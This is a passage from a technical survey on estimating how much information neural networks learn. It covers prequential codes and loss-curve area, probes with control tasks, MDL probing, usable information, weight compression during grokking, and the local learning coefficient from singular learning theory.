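(The paper's text gives 24.1 for the variational code on MNIST.) The prequential code uses about 0.9 bits per CIFAR10 label and 0.07 bits per MNIST label. The network with the best prequential result on CIFAR10 classified 93.3% of the test images correctly, compared with less than 70% for the best network for the variational code.

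Such a large gap was unexpected. Under classical assumptions, two-part and prequential codes are both about nH + (d/2) log n bits long for n labels, where H is the entropy per label and d is the number of parameters. For a million parameters and 50,000 labels, the second term alone is about 7.8 million bits, or 47 times the length of the uniform code. Neural networks evidently don't satisfy those assumptions. Blier and Ollivier could not say why the variational code did so badly on its own objective. The search for Q may have been poor, or the bell-shaped distributions they allowed may not have been flexible enough.

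The prequential code has a weakness too, because a large network can predict very badly after seeing only a few examples. On CIFAR10, the best network predicted new labels better than a uniform guess after about 1,000 examples, but it needed about 5,000 before later savings in code length made up for the bad start. Switching between networks during transmission reduces this early inefficiency.

Blier and Ollivier trained a small network on MNIST to minimise the variational code length. With random labels, the code length settled at that of the uniform code, and the weights contained no information. With the true labels, about half of the description length was information in the weights. The variational code length is Achille and colleagues' penalised loss with β = 1, at which memorising a label saves no bits overall.

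### The area under the loss curve

The prequential length covers both the labels and the trained network. To estimate the network's share, we can subtract the number of bits that the labels would take for someone who already had the network. The loss of the final network p_n on each label gives that number, so the estimate is the sum over all examples of

−log p_{i−1}(y_i|x_i) + log p_n(y_i|x_i).

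On a plot of loss against the number of examples seen, this is roughly the area under the curve and above its final level. Blier and Ollivier suggested reading the difference as the information that the weights contain about the data, and *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks* (2020) developed it into a measure. The reasoning follows an identity for Kolmogorov complexity called the symmetry of information. For a dataset D and a trained network θ, and ignoring small terms,

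K(θ) = K(D, θ) − K(D|θ).

The prequential length takes the place of the first term on the right, and the final network's loss takes the place of the second.

The scaling law from the previous section shows how this area grows. Suppose the loss after i examples is L + B/i^b, where L is the level it would reach with unlimited data. After n examples, the area is about

B · n^(1−b) · b/(1−b).

With b = 0.3, ten times more data increases the area only about fivefold. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) reports that the estimated information content of language models also grows more slowly than their training data.

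This estimate is not the length of any valid code for the network, because every bit of the prequential code helps to encode a label and no separate part describes the weights. A receiver could not rebuild the network from the "area" alone.

Finzi and colleagues explain that the area is also not an upper bound on K(θ), because it is the difference between two upper bounds. If the final network's loss overstates K(D|θ), we subtract too much. For example, if a network copies each label into the last digits of an unused weight, its predictions never improve, so the area is zero even though the weights contain every label. Finzi and colleagues add that the symmetry of information doesn't limit running time, so a program of the estimated length might take far longer to produce the network than training did. They still use the area as a rough estimate of epiplexity (discussed in a later section),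 but prefer requential codes, which describe the network explicitly.

The choice of final loss determines whether memorised noise counts as something the network has learned. If a network has memorised all 50,000 random CIFAR10 labels, the prequential length is at least about 166,000 bits. The final loss on the training labels is close to zero, so subtracting it leaves about the same number of bits, all of them memorised noise. Subtracting the loss that the final network would have on 50,000 new examples instead leaves little or nothing.

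Yang and colleagues study the version with the training loss, which they call the prequential regret. They prove that, on average, it is at least as large as a description length for the weights. This description length uses a code based on how often the training procedure would produce each set of weights for the given images if the labels varied. Nobody can compute that code, but the bound still makes Blier and Ollivier's reading of the regret more precise.

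The proof requires the network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as an observer who knew its exact weights could. The network that hides labels in an unused weight violates this condition. Yang and colleagues note that the condition also fails under strong memorisation, when the weights nearly determine the labels. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee under strong memorisation, where we most need to separate structure from noise.

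Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR10 and found that the regret correlated with the gap between test and training performance at about 0.92. Part of this correlation is built in, because the regret adds up losses on examples the network had not yet seen and subtracts losses on examples it had seen. Since networks with a higher regret tended to have a larger gap, a high regret is better read as a warning of overfitting than as a measure of useful structure.

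Donoway and colleagues define the excess description length as the prequential code length minus the loss on new data. They want to know whether further training teaches a language model a new ability or only brings out one it already has. If the model already has the ability, a few examples should be enough to bring it out, so the excess should stay small. For random labels they prove that the expected excess is zero, assuming that memorisation leaves the loss on new examples at the level of a uniform guess. A network that has memorised random labels is often confidently wrong about new ones, which pushes its loss above that level and can make the excess negative. Donoway and colleagues accept negative values as a sign that training has damaged generalization.

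A 2026 application suggests that the area is informative despite these flaws. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour and a watermark also gave clues to the answer. To estimate the description length of a network that relied on one clue, they shuffled the other clues in the training data and measured the area. They then added the expected loss on N labels to see which clue gave the shortest total for each N.

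With little data, networks should rely on the simple but unreliable colour. They should switch to the digit's shape once its better predictions save more bits than its longer description adds. A watermark from a large set of patterns takes still longer to describe, so networks should rely on it only with even more data. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across the configurations tested. Real networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

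### Probes and control tasks

The area estimate covers everything a network learned from a dataset, but researchers often want to know about one property. Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, called a representation. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a representation. The original network stays fixed while the probe trains. High accuracy is supposed to show that the representation encodes the property.

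In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this assumption on ELMo, a language model that produces a representation for every word in a sentence. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so the probe had to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

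On ELMo's first layer, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% accuracy on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, so memorisation could account for much of its accuracy on the real tags. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags but only 71.2% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, and recommend probes with high selectivity. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and hardly changed the accuracy on the real tags.

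Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 points on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. The first layer may simply make individual words easier to recognise.

Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to the language models LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning will recover an answer when researchers patch them into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the control shuffles the labels among states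 at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.26 for Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

Two papers criticize control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they look nothing like language, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its accuracy on the real ones, although other tests suggested that this probe learned little by itself. The paper argues that a representation that identifies the word already contains what a probe needs for the control task, so high accuracy on that task need not come from the probe. The probe still has to learn which tag goes with which word, and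 accuracy does not measure how much it has to learn.

### Code length in place of accuracy

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. It uses two codes. The variational code counts the information in the probe's weights and the remaining loss on the labels. The online (prequential) code trains the probe on growing shares of the data, starting with 0.1%, and encodes each new block with the probe trained so far. A property that is easy to read from the representations gives a short code, either because a simple probe is enough or because the probe learns from few examples.

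Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's test on about 950,000 labelled words, using a probe with two hidden layers. Each cell gives the result for the real tags, then the result for the random tags. Code lengths are in kilobits. Layer 0 represents each word without its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
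| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but its code for them is much longer. At layer 1, accuracy differs by less than 6 points, while the code lengths differ by a factor of more than five. The variational method also removes unneeded units from the probe. At layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers keep 55 and 35 of their 1,000 units for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

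Code length was also more stable than accuracy. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by code length.

The two codes agree closely here, unlike in Blier and Ollivier's experiments. Voita and Titov suspect this is because they used a different variational method. Probes are also much smaller than image classifiers, which may make a good Q easier to find.

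They also compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above layer 0 were random. On a larger set of part-of-speech data, using the random weights lowered the probe's accuracy at layer 1 only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but lengthened the online code from 192 to 294 kilobits. Training had therefore made the tags considerably easier to extract, which is hard to see from accuracy alone.

### Two representations with equal accuracy

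The two measures can give different results. Suppose a text contains 10,000 words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 512. Each vocabulary word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, and its class is the same throughout the text. Representation A is a single number, positive for one class and negative for the other. Representation B has 512 numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so it only identifies the word.

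An ideal probe on A has to choose between two rules, "positive means noun" and "positive means verb". The first label takes 1 bit to encode and determines the rule, so all later labels take 0 bits. An ideal probe on B has to learn a separate tag for each word. It needs 1 bit the first time each word appears, for a total of 512 bits once every word has appeared. By the end of the text both probes are 100% accurate, but the code length is 1 bit for A and 512 bits for B.

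Now suppose A is noisy, with the wrong sign at random 5% of the time. Each label then takes about 0.286 bits to encode, however much data the probe sees. For a text of 1,000 words, in which some of the vocabulary has not yet appeared, the expected code lengths are about 287 bits for A and 440 bits for B. For 10,000 words they are about 2,865 and 512 bits, so the ranking reverses.

### Rankings that change with the dataset

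Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object to MDL probing on these grounds and show that such reversals also occur with real data. In part-of-speech tagging with a dataset of 461 words, ELMo's layer 0 had the shortest code, at 885 nats against 1,009 for layer 1. With 474,838 words, layer 1 had the shortest code and layer 0 by far the longest, so a researcher who used only the small dataset would have picked the wrong layer for most purposes.

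They propose to fix a target loss ε in advance and count only the loss above it:

SDL = the sum over i of max(0, L_i − ε),

where L_i is the expected loss on new data after training on i examples. This is the surplus description length. Once the loss reaches ε, further data add nothing, so the score stops depending on the size of the dataset. In the noisy example with ε = 0.1 bits, B scores about 340 bits, while A never reaches the target and its score grows without limit. On the full set of part-of-speech tags, with ε = 0.1 nats, layer 1 scored 2,765 nats and layer 2 scored 7,070. Layer 0 had not reached the target, so its 40,883 nats were only a lower bound. The small dataset gave lower bounds for all three layers, which is a useful warning that it was too small.

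The target has to be achievable, and someone has to choose it. Donoway and colleagues avoid the choice by subtracting the test loss that the trained network reached, which never gives a higher value than subtracting the best achievable loss. However, their version again depends on dataset size. Whitney and colleagues concede that when only a fixed amount of data will ever be available, comparing representations at that size may be right, but surplus description length is better for describing the representation itself.

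### Information that a probe can use

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues raised a more fundamental objection in 2020. A representation is computed from the sentence, so it cannot contain more Shannon information about the tags than the sentence does. If probing is meant to measure that information, the raw text is always the best representation, and a network can only lose information from one layer to the next.

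*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) replies, in effect, that Shannon information is the wrong quantity. Intercepted messages in an enemy's cipher contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but it is of no use to anyone who cannot break the cipher. The paper therefore fixes a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and defines usable information as

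I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The first term is the lowest average loss that a predictor in V can reach on Y without seeing X, and the second is the lowest it can reach when it sees X. If V contains every possible function, the difference is ordinary mutual information. For a narrower family, processing can create usable information, just as decryption does. A network can therefore make information about tags more usable from layer to layer, even though the Shannon information never increases.

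*Conditional probing* (2021) extends the idea to measure how much usable information a representation adds to a baseline, such as the word without its context. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses usable information as a common scale in bits. It also applies the measure to single examples, where the value can be negative if a predictor does better by ignoring the input.

Usable information does not replace code length, because it assumes that the best predictor in V is already known. In the noise-free example above, a linear probe gets 1 bit of usable information per label from both A and B, but the code length is longer for B because the probe has to learn 512 separate facts.

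### Readable properties that the network ignores

A short code for a property does not show that the network uses it, because the network could represent the property in a form that is very easy to read and then ignore it in later layers. High probe accuracy does not show use either. In the control task, which is an extreme case, a probe reads random tags from layer 0 with 96.3% accuracy, although ELMo cannot be using tags that Hewitt and Liang made up. Code length helps in this case because the code for the random tags is long.

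In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues measured both how readable features are in an image classifier and how much they influence its decisions. They extracted 10,000 features from the classifier's second-to-last layer and used usable information to find how early in the network a linear probe could read each one. Features that became readable only in late layers, such as whiskers and insect legs, tended to influence decisions less than simple ones such as colours. Important features became readable in earlier layers as training progressed. Readability and use are therefore related, but how much the classifier uses an individual feature can't be inferred from its readability alone.

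To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change the property and see whether the output changes. Marty and colleagues shuffled the colours, digits or watermarks across the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. Such tests work best when researchers can change one property without affecting the others, which is much harder for grammar in ordinary text than for the colour of a digit.

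### Scores on the five checks

The area estimate passes the first check because the loss on repeating data falls almost at once. It passes the second only if one subtracts the final loss on new data, which gives memorised random labels about zero bits or less, as it should. Subtracting the final training loss instead gives them their full 166,000 bits. The version using new data also passes the third check, because the loss keeps falling for longer on structured data than on repeating data.

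On the fourth check, the area does not depend directly on the number of parameters, and subtracting the final loss removes most of the entropy. But for large datasets, the area is a small difference between two large numbers. Ten billion tokens at a final loss of 4 bits per token take 40 billion bits to encode, and an error of 0.01 bits per token in the final loss changes the area by 100 million bits.

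The fifth check is the hardest for the area to pass. If two training runs end with equally good networks, the one with the slower start still has a larger area. The area also includes whatever the network learned and later forgot. Donoway and colleagues defend this dependence on the training procedure because procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information. That is a good reason to use the area to compare datasets or procedures, but the area still isn't a property of the finished network.

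MDL probing does better on the fifth check because it examines a fixed network. But a short code may only mean that the labels are easy, so the score has to be a comparison. One option is to subtract the code length from the code length for the same architecture with random weights. In Voita and Titov's comparison, this difference is 102 kilobits for part-of-speech tags. Labels that follow a trivial repeating pattern would score near zero, because both codes are short.

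For random data, the probe must use examples that the network did not train on. A network that has memorised random labels for its training images makes those labels easy to read, so a probe trained and tested on the same images would indicate a lot of structure. With new images and new random labels, the trained network has no advantage. The difference in code length grows with the number of labels in the probing dataset unless one uses surplus description length, though it doesn't simply follow the number of parameters. It also covers only the property the researcher chose to test, so adding up the scores for many properties would count shared information more than once and miss everything that nobody labelled.

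## Compressing a network's weights during grokking

The size of a trained network's compressed weights reflects everything in the network, not just the properties that a probe tests for. Raw weights hardly compress, but much of their random detail has no effect on the network's predictions. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) therefore discarded as much of this detail as they could before compressing. They used this method to study grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalises.

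### Coffee and cream

The method follows *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014), which simulated cream mixing into coffee. The cup is easy to describe at the start, when the cream sits on top of the coffee, and again once the two are fully mixed. In between, the cream forms tendrils that take much longer to describe. Entropy doesn't reflect this rise and fall in complexity, because it keeps increasing until the end.

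The simulated cup is a square grid in which each cell holds either cream or coffee. At every step, the program swaps two neighbouring cells with different contents. To measure the structure in the grid, Aaronson and colleagues first coarse-grained (blurred) it by replacing each cell with the average of a small square around it and sorting the averages into three levels (mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream). They then compressed the result with gzip. The compressed size of the original grid, their estimate of entropy, rose throughout. The compressed size of the coarse-grained grid rose and then fell, with a peak roughly proportional to the width of the grid.

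A second version of the simulation, in which the cream particles moved independently and any number could share a cell, exposed a flaw in this measure. The file size again rose and fell, although in theory the coarse-grained picture should stay simple in this case. The expected amount of cream in a cell depends only on its row and the time, and averages over large enough squares stay close to this expected amount. The grid size and the number of steps are therefore almost enough to reproduce the picture.

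The extra bits came from rows whose average was close to the boundary between two levels. Tiny fluctuations pushed some cells in such a row above the boundary and others below it, and gzip had to store the random pattern. Aaronson and colleagues corrected this by using seven levels instead of three and by changing any cell within one level of the most common value in its row to that value. The curve for independent particles then became much flatter, while the curve for swapping particles still rose and fell.

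A short program with access to random bits produces every state of the cup, so these states almost always have low sophistication. Aaronson and colleagues describe their measure as a version of sophistication with severely limited resources. For each grid, it allows only one model, the set of all grids with the same coarse-grained picture. This makes the measure easy to compute, but what counts as noise depends on the choice of averaging rule.

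### Modular addition

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, 100 + 50 is 37, and there are 113², or 12,769, pairs of numbers to add. The network is trained on the answers to some of these pairs and tested on the rest. Each number is given to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 50 comes after 49. Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small networks can learn all the training answers quickly, fail on the other pairs for a long time, and then rather suddenly get them right. In one example from DeMoss and colleagues, the network fitted the training data within a few hundred steps but needed about 100,000 to generalise.

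The task is useful because we know what the network could store if it memorized the answers and if it learned the rule. With a fifth of the pairs used for training, a table of their answers has 2,554 entries of 6.82 bits each, or about 17,400 bits. The rule fits in one line of code. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network carries out the rule. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, using a sine and a cosine, and combines the two angles to get the angle of the sum. Since a full turn returns to the same angle, sums wrap around automatically. The network does this at several frequencies at once.

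### The compression procedure

DeMoss and colleagues use the loss to decide which details of the weights matter:

1. Split each weight matrix into a sum of simple components, ordered by size (a singular value decomposition). Keep the largest ones until their sizes add up to a chosen share τ of the total.
2. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of a chosen step Δ.
3. Run the simplified network on the training data, and reject it if its loss differs from the original loss by ε or more.
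4. Otherwise, compress the simplified weights with bzip2, a standard program, and note the size of the file.
5. Repeat with other values of τ and Δ, which an optimizer picks based on earlier results, and report the smallest file.

The first step saves space only if a few components are enough. A 128 by 512 matrix has 65,536 entries, and each component takes about 640 numbers, so ten components take about 6,400. Using more than 102 components saves no space, so in that case the procedure keeps the original matrix.

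For the main results, DeMoss and colleagues set the tolerance ε to 1. If the loss is in nats per example, as is usual, this is generous. A uniform guess among 113 answers has a loss of 4.73 nats, and if a network was certain of every correct answer, its compressed version could assign each one a probability of only 37%. In principle, MDL sets the tolerance at the value that minimizes the file size plus the total loss. An extra nat on each of 2,554 examples adds about 3,700 bits to the total loss, so it is worth accepting if it shortens the file by more than that. In practice, DeMoss and colleagues tried a range of tolerances. Looser ones gave smaller files, but the files still grew and then shrank during training.

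### The rise and fall of the file size

DeMoss and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. The compressed weight files grew as the networks memorised their training answers and shrank as the networks generalised. Networks trained without regularisation (methods that discourage complicated weights) also memorised the answers but never generalised, and their files usually stayed large.

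An untrained network predicts no better than chance, so the procedure can discard nearly everything in it without changing the loss much. The compressed size therefore starts small and grows early in training. Compressing the weights directly gives files 30 to 40 times larger, and their size barely changes during training.

Even the smaller files seem to be much larger than the task requires. Based on its dimensions, the network for addition has about 226,000 parameters, or 7.2 million bits at 32 bits each. Dividing this by 30 to 40 gives a file of roughly 200,000 bits, more than ten times the size of a table of the training answers. DeMoss and colleagues also used their file sizes to calculate an upper limit on each network's error on new examples, but none of the networks compressed well enough for the limit to guarantee anything. The change in file size during training is therefore more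 informative than the size itself.

### Evidence that a rule replaces the memorised answers

The file probably shrank because the network replaced memorised noise with a shorter rule. We know that the smaller file contains more structure only because the network also became accurate on new pairs. File size alone doesn't separate noise from structure, so someone with a single network and no test data couldn't use it to tell whether the network had learned addition.

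Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tracked the rule and the memorised answers separately in 29 transformers that grokked addition modulo 97. All 29 fitted the training data within 250 steps but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% accuracy on new pairs. They used two losses introduced by Nanda and colleagues. The first is computed with only the frequencies that the final solution uses, so it falls when the rule is in place. The second is computed with those frequencies removed, so it rises when the network can no longer produce the training answers without the rule.

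On average, the first loss was halfway through its fall about 2,000 steps before the network reached 95% accuracy. The second was halfway through its rise about 1,000 steps later. The network therefore built the rule before it lost the memorised answers. Meanwhile, the number of components that each weight matrix needed to keep the outputs nearly unchanged dropped from 27–53 to 8–13. The trained networks used about four frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, so one would expect about eight components. These measurements are much better evidence than file size alone that the trained network contains mostly the rule.

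The Kolmogorov complexity of the network may hardly change during grokking, because a short description of the training run is enough to rebuild the weights at any step. The compressed file size is only an upper bound on this complexity, so it can fall while the complexity stays the same. The fall shows only that the network has a shorter description within one restricted class, rounded matrices with few components.

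### Whether compression causes grokking

DeMoss and colleagues suggest that the change in complexity is the central mechanism of grokking. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark had already attributed grokking to compression in *Grokking as Simplification*, using a different measure.

The timing in Mehendale and Chopra's experiments is evidence against this. They measured the effective rank of the weight matrix that feeds the network's main processing layer. Effective rank equals the number of components if all of them are the same size, and is lower if a few are much larger than the rest. It fell fastest about 900 steps after the network reached 95% accuracy. In 28 of the 29 networks, it began to fall only after accuracy on new pairs had started to rise.

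They also limited the number of components from the start of training by writing a matrix as the product of two narrower ones. If compression drove grokking, this should have made it happen sooner. With a limit of 32 components on the same matrix, the networks generalised after 14,350 steps on average, compared with 14,100 for a control with no limit. The control also used a product of two matrices, which mattered because this change alone made a simpler type of network grok seven to eight times sooner. Tighter limits delayed or prevented grokking. Limits on the matrix that represents the input numbers stopped 15 of 20 networks from grokking.

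Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, reach the opposite conclusion. They measured how evenly a network's internal activity spreads over the available dimensions. This spread narrowed before the network generalised, and preventing it from narrowing delayed grokking. The two sets of results concern different quantities, so they don't necessarily conflict. A network may need some compression to generalise, even if forcing compression early doesn't make it generalise.

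### Other compressors and other networks

The results depend on the compressor even within the original experiments. When DeMoss and colleagues rounded the weights without the first step, the compressed files were about twice as large. In networks trained with ordinary weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, this simpler method did not detect the rise and fall for addition and subtraction.

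The main experiments also favoured the full method, because training encouraged the two kinds of simplicity that the compressor exploits. Besides using weight decay, DeMoss and colleagues added noise to the weights during training, which makes rounding less harmful, and penalised high effective rank.

In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) check this with a very different compressor. They round the weights, write them in binary, and cut each layer of binary digits into blocks of 4 by 4. They then look up each block's complexity in a table based on simulations of small Turing machines. On a modular arithmetic task, this measure stayed high until the network generalised, then fell and kept falling. The fall during grokking matches the result from the other compressor, but the rise during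 memorisation is missing, because this method doesn't use the loss and so counts the random starting weights as complex.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues also applied their measure to much larger networks. The measure fell during the training of Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model. In 100 trained image networks, the leading binary digits of the weights were less complex than those of random weights. These results also link training to compressible weights, but they don't show a network replacing a memorised table with a rule, because Pythia-1B saw its training text only once and had no separate memorisation phase.

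Some networks generalise with little compression. Mehendale and Chopra trained a one-hidden-layer network to add modulo 97, using squared-error loss. It became perfectly accurate on new pairs, but keeping its outputs nearly unchanged still required at least 122 of the 128 components of its first weight matrix. The matrix's effective rank began to fall only after the network had generalised, and fell by about 10% in total. The size of this fall depended mainly on the training algorithm's settings. DeMoss and colleagues' method would therefore probably detect little change when such a network learns the rule.

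Networks that learn the same rule can also differ in compressibility. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared networks that grokked modular addition with networks that learned it steadily. Both kinds used sines and cosines in the same way. The researchers measured compressibility by removing the smallest weights and checking how much accuracy remained. By this measure, some of the steadily trained networks were up to five times more compressible than the grokked ones. Compressibility was unrelated to the loss on new data or to the local learning coefficient, which the next section explains.

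*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports a more extreme result: keeping 64 of 128 components reduced accuracy to chance. This experiment compressed the difference between the final and initial weights, not the final weights. If weight decay has erased the random initial weights, that difference contains them with the opposite sign, and a few components can't reproduce them. The result therefore doesn't show that the final weights are incompressible.

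The time of measurement also matters. Truong (2026) found in *At-Grok Is Not Converged* that the effective rank of the matrix representing the input numbers kept falling for 10,000 or more steps after a network generalised. The rank at the moment of generalisation was three to five times higher than its final value in simple networks, and 1.3 to 1.5 times higher in transformers.

### Weight decay

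Weight decay can make a network more compressible even if the network learns nothing. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, it multiplied every weight by 0.999 at each step, which shrank the random starting weights to 2% of their original size over 4,000 steps. This alone reduced the effective rank to about 60% of its initial value, whether or not the network later generalised.

DeMoss and colleagues compared regularized networks that generalized with unregularized ones that didn't, so the two groups differed in regularization as well as in what they had learned. A better comparison uses networks that have weight decay but still fail to generalize. Mehendale and Chopra had seven of these, although six had weaker weight decay than the main group. The effective rank of these seven networks fell by 15–23% after step 4,000, compared with about 60% in the networks that grokked. Weight decay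 therefore explains some of the compression but probably not most of it.

The amount of weight decay also affects whether grokking happens. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) identifies it as the most important factor and finds it useful only within a narrow range. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a 12,000-parameter network was trained to add modulo 10. It generalised in 20% of runs without weight decay, 90% with weight decay of 0.1, and none with 1.0, although 1.0 worked well for the larger transformers above. Weight decay isn't essential, however. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) describes networks that grokked modular addition without it and relied on a similarly small set of frequencies.

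### Applying the five checks

The compressed size should be small for repeating data, because a network needs very little information to continue a sequence like 010101, and the procedure can discard any other information in the weights.

Random data are a much bigger problem. If the procedure is applied to the CIFAR10 network that memorised 50,000 random labels, a tolerance of 1 nat lets the simplified network lose up to about 1.44 of the 3.32 bits per label. The file must still contain the remaining bits, at least 94,000 in total, so the measure fails the second check. It also fails the third, because a network that has learned a simple rule can have a smaller file than one that has memorised noise. In the grokking experiments, the file size falls just when the network learns to generalise.

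A possible remedy is to use new examples in step 3 and reject a simplified network only if its loss on them rises. For random labels, even a network with all its weights set to zero would pass, so the score would be close to zero. A network that had memorised its answers for modular addition would also score close to zero until it started to learn the rule, so the curve would rise during grokking instead of falling. The score might still include some memorised answers, because the procedure can't always remove them without damaging the rule.

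Discarding detail should make the score less dependent on the number of parameters, but DeMoss and colleagues tested only small networks with one or two layers. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found only a weak relation between network size and their score. However, they divide a network's complexity by that of random weights, so the same score means more bits in a larger network. The entropy of the data still affects the result when a network memorises the data, because more random labels require a larger file.

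The compressed size passes the fifth check because it depends only on the final weights and the loss on a fixed dataset. It can differ between two networks trained on the same data, as it should. But results from Manning-Coe and colleagues suggest it can also differ between networks that have learned the same rule equally well, because it partly reflects how the weights encode that rule.

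## The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how precisely one has to set a network's weights to keep its loss low. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models with redundant parameters. The LLC needs no compressor, so unlike the size of a compressed network, it doesn't depend on which kinds of simplicity a compressor can exploit.

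### Redundant weights

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged, so the data can determine only the product ab. Larger networks have many more such redundancies. A network of ten linear layers, each with a 100 by 100 weight matrix, has 100,000 weights, but the product of the ten matrices has 10,000 entries. If later layers multiply a unit's output by zero, the weights leading into that unit can take any value.

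A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters has a first-order effect on the predictions. All other models, including neural networks, are singular. In a regular model with d parameters and n data items, stating the parameters takes about (d/2) log n bits. This formula gives far too high a figure for neural networks, as the CIFAR10 results in the section on prequential codes showed. For singular models, a smaller number replaces d/2.

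### The volume law

Let w* be a set of weights at a local minimum of the expected loss on new data, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above that minimum. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC, λ, by how this volume shrinks as ε approaches 0:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant, and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. If m is 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify the weights that precisely. In a regular model, halving ε shrinks the region by a factor of √2 in each of the d directions, which gives λ = d/2.

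The table shows three cases with two weights, each between −1 and 1. The last column gives the number of bits the weights take in a two-part code for a million data items, according to a theorem explained below.

| Loss above the minimum | Region below ε | Area | λ | λ log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | Disc of radius √ε | πε | 1 | 20 bits |
| w₁² | Strip of width 2√ε | 4√ε | 1/2 | 10 bits |
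| w₁²w₂⁴ | Cross with tapering arms | about 8ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 5 bits |

The first case is regular. In the second, w₂ has no effect. In the third, both weights matter, but each has little effect when the other is close to zero. With ε = 0.0001, the three regions cover 0.008%, 1% and 19% of the square, so the last solution needs by far the least precision. All three have a multiplicity of 1. The loss w₁²w₂² has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, so its region is larger than the strip in the second case by a factor that grows with log(1/ε).

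### A two-part code for singular models

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues prove that λ determines the length of a two-part code. Suppose that n data items are independent draws from a distribution that the network can represent exactly. Then there is a two-part code whose redundancy is

λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1).

Redundancy is the number of bits beyond what someone who already knew the true distribution would need. The proof builds the code as follows:

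1. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions. Every distribution that the network can produce is within ε of one on the list, measured in extra bits per data item.
2. They give each listed distribution a code based on the share of all possible weights that come within about ε of it. If the share is 1 in 2^k, the code has k bits, so distributions that many different weights produce have short codes.
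3. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best, names the closest one on the list, and encodes the data with it.
4. They choose ε proportional to 1/n, so the approximation adds only a constant number of bits over all n items. A finer list would lengthen the first part for little gain, because sampling error already puts the best fit about 1/n away from the truth. A coarser list would add more to the second part than it saves in the first.
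5. By the volume law, naming a distribution at this precision takes λ log n − (m−1) log log n bits, plus a constant.

A more complex solution gives a shorter total code only if there are enough data. Suppose one solution has λ = 10, while another has λ = 100 but uses 0.01 fewer bits to encode each item. The second takes 90 log n more bits to describe, so its total code is shorter only above about 155,000 items. The preferred solution changes abruptly at that point, which singular learning theory describes as a phase transition.

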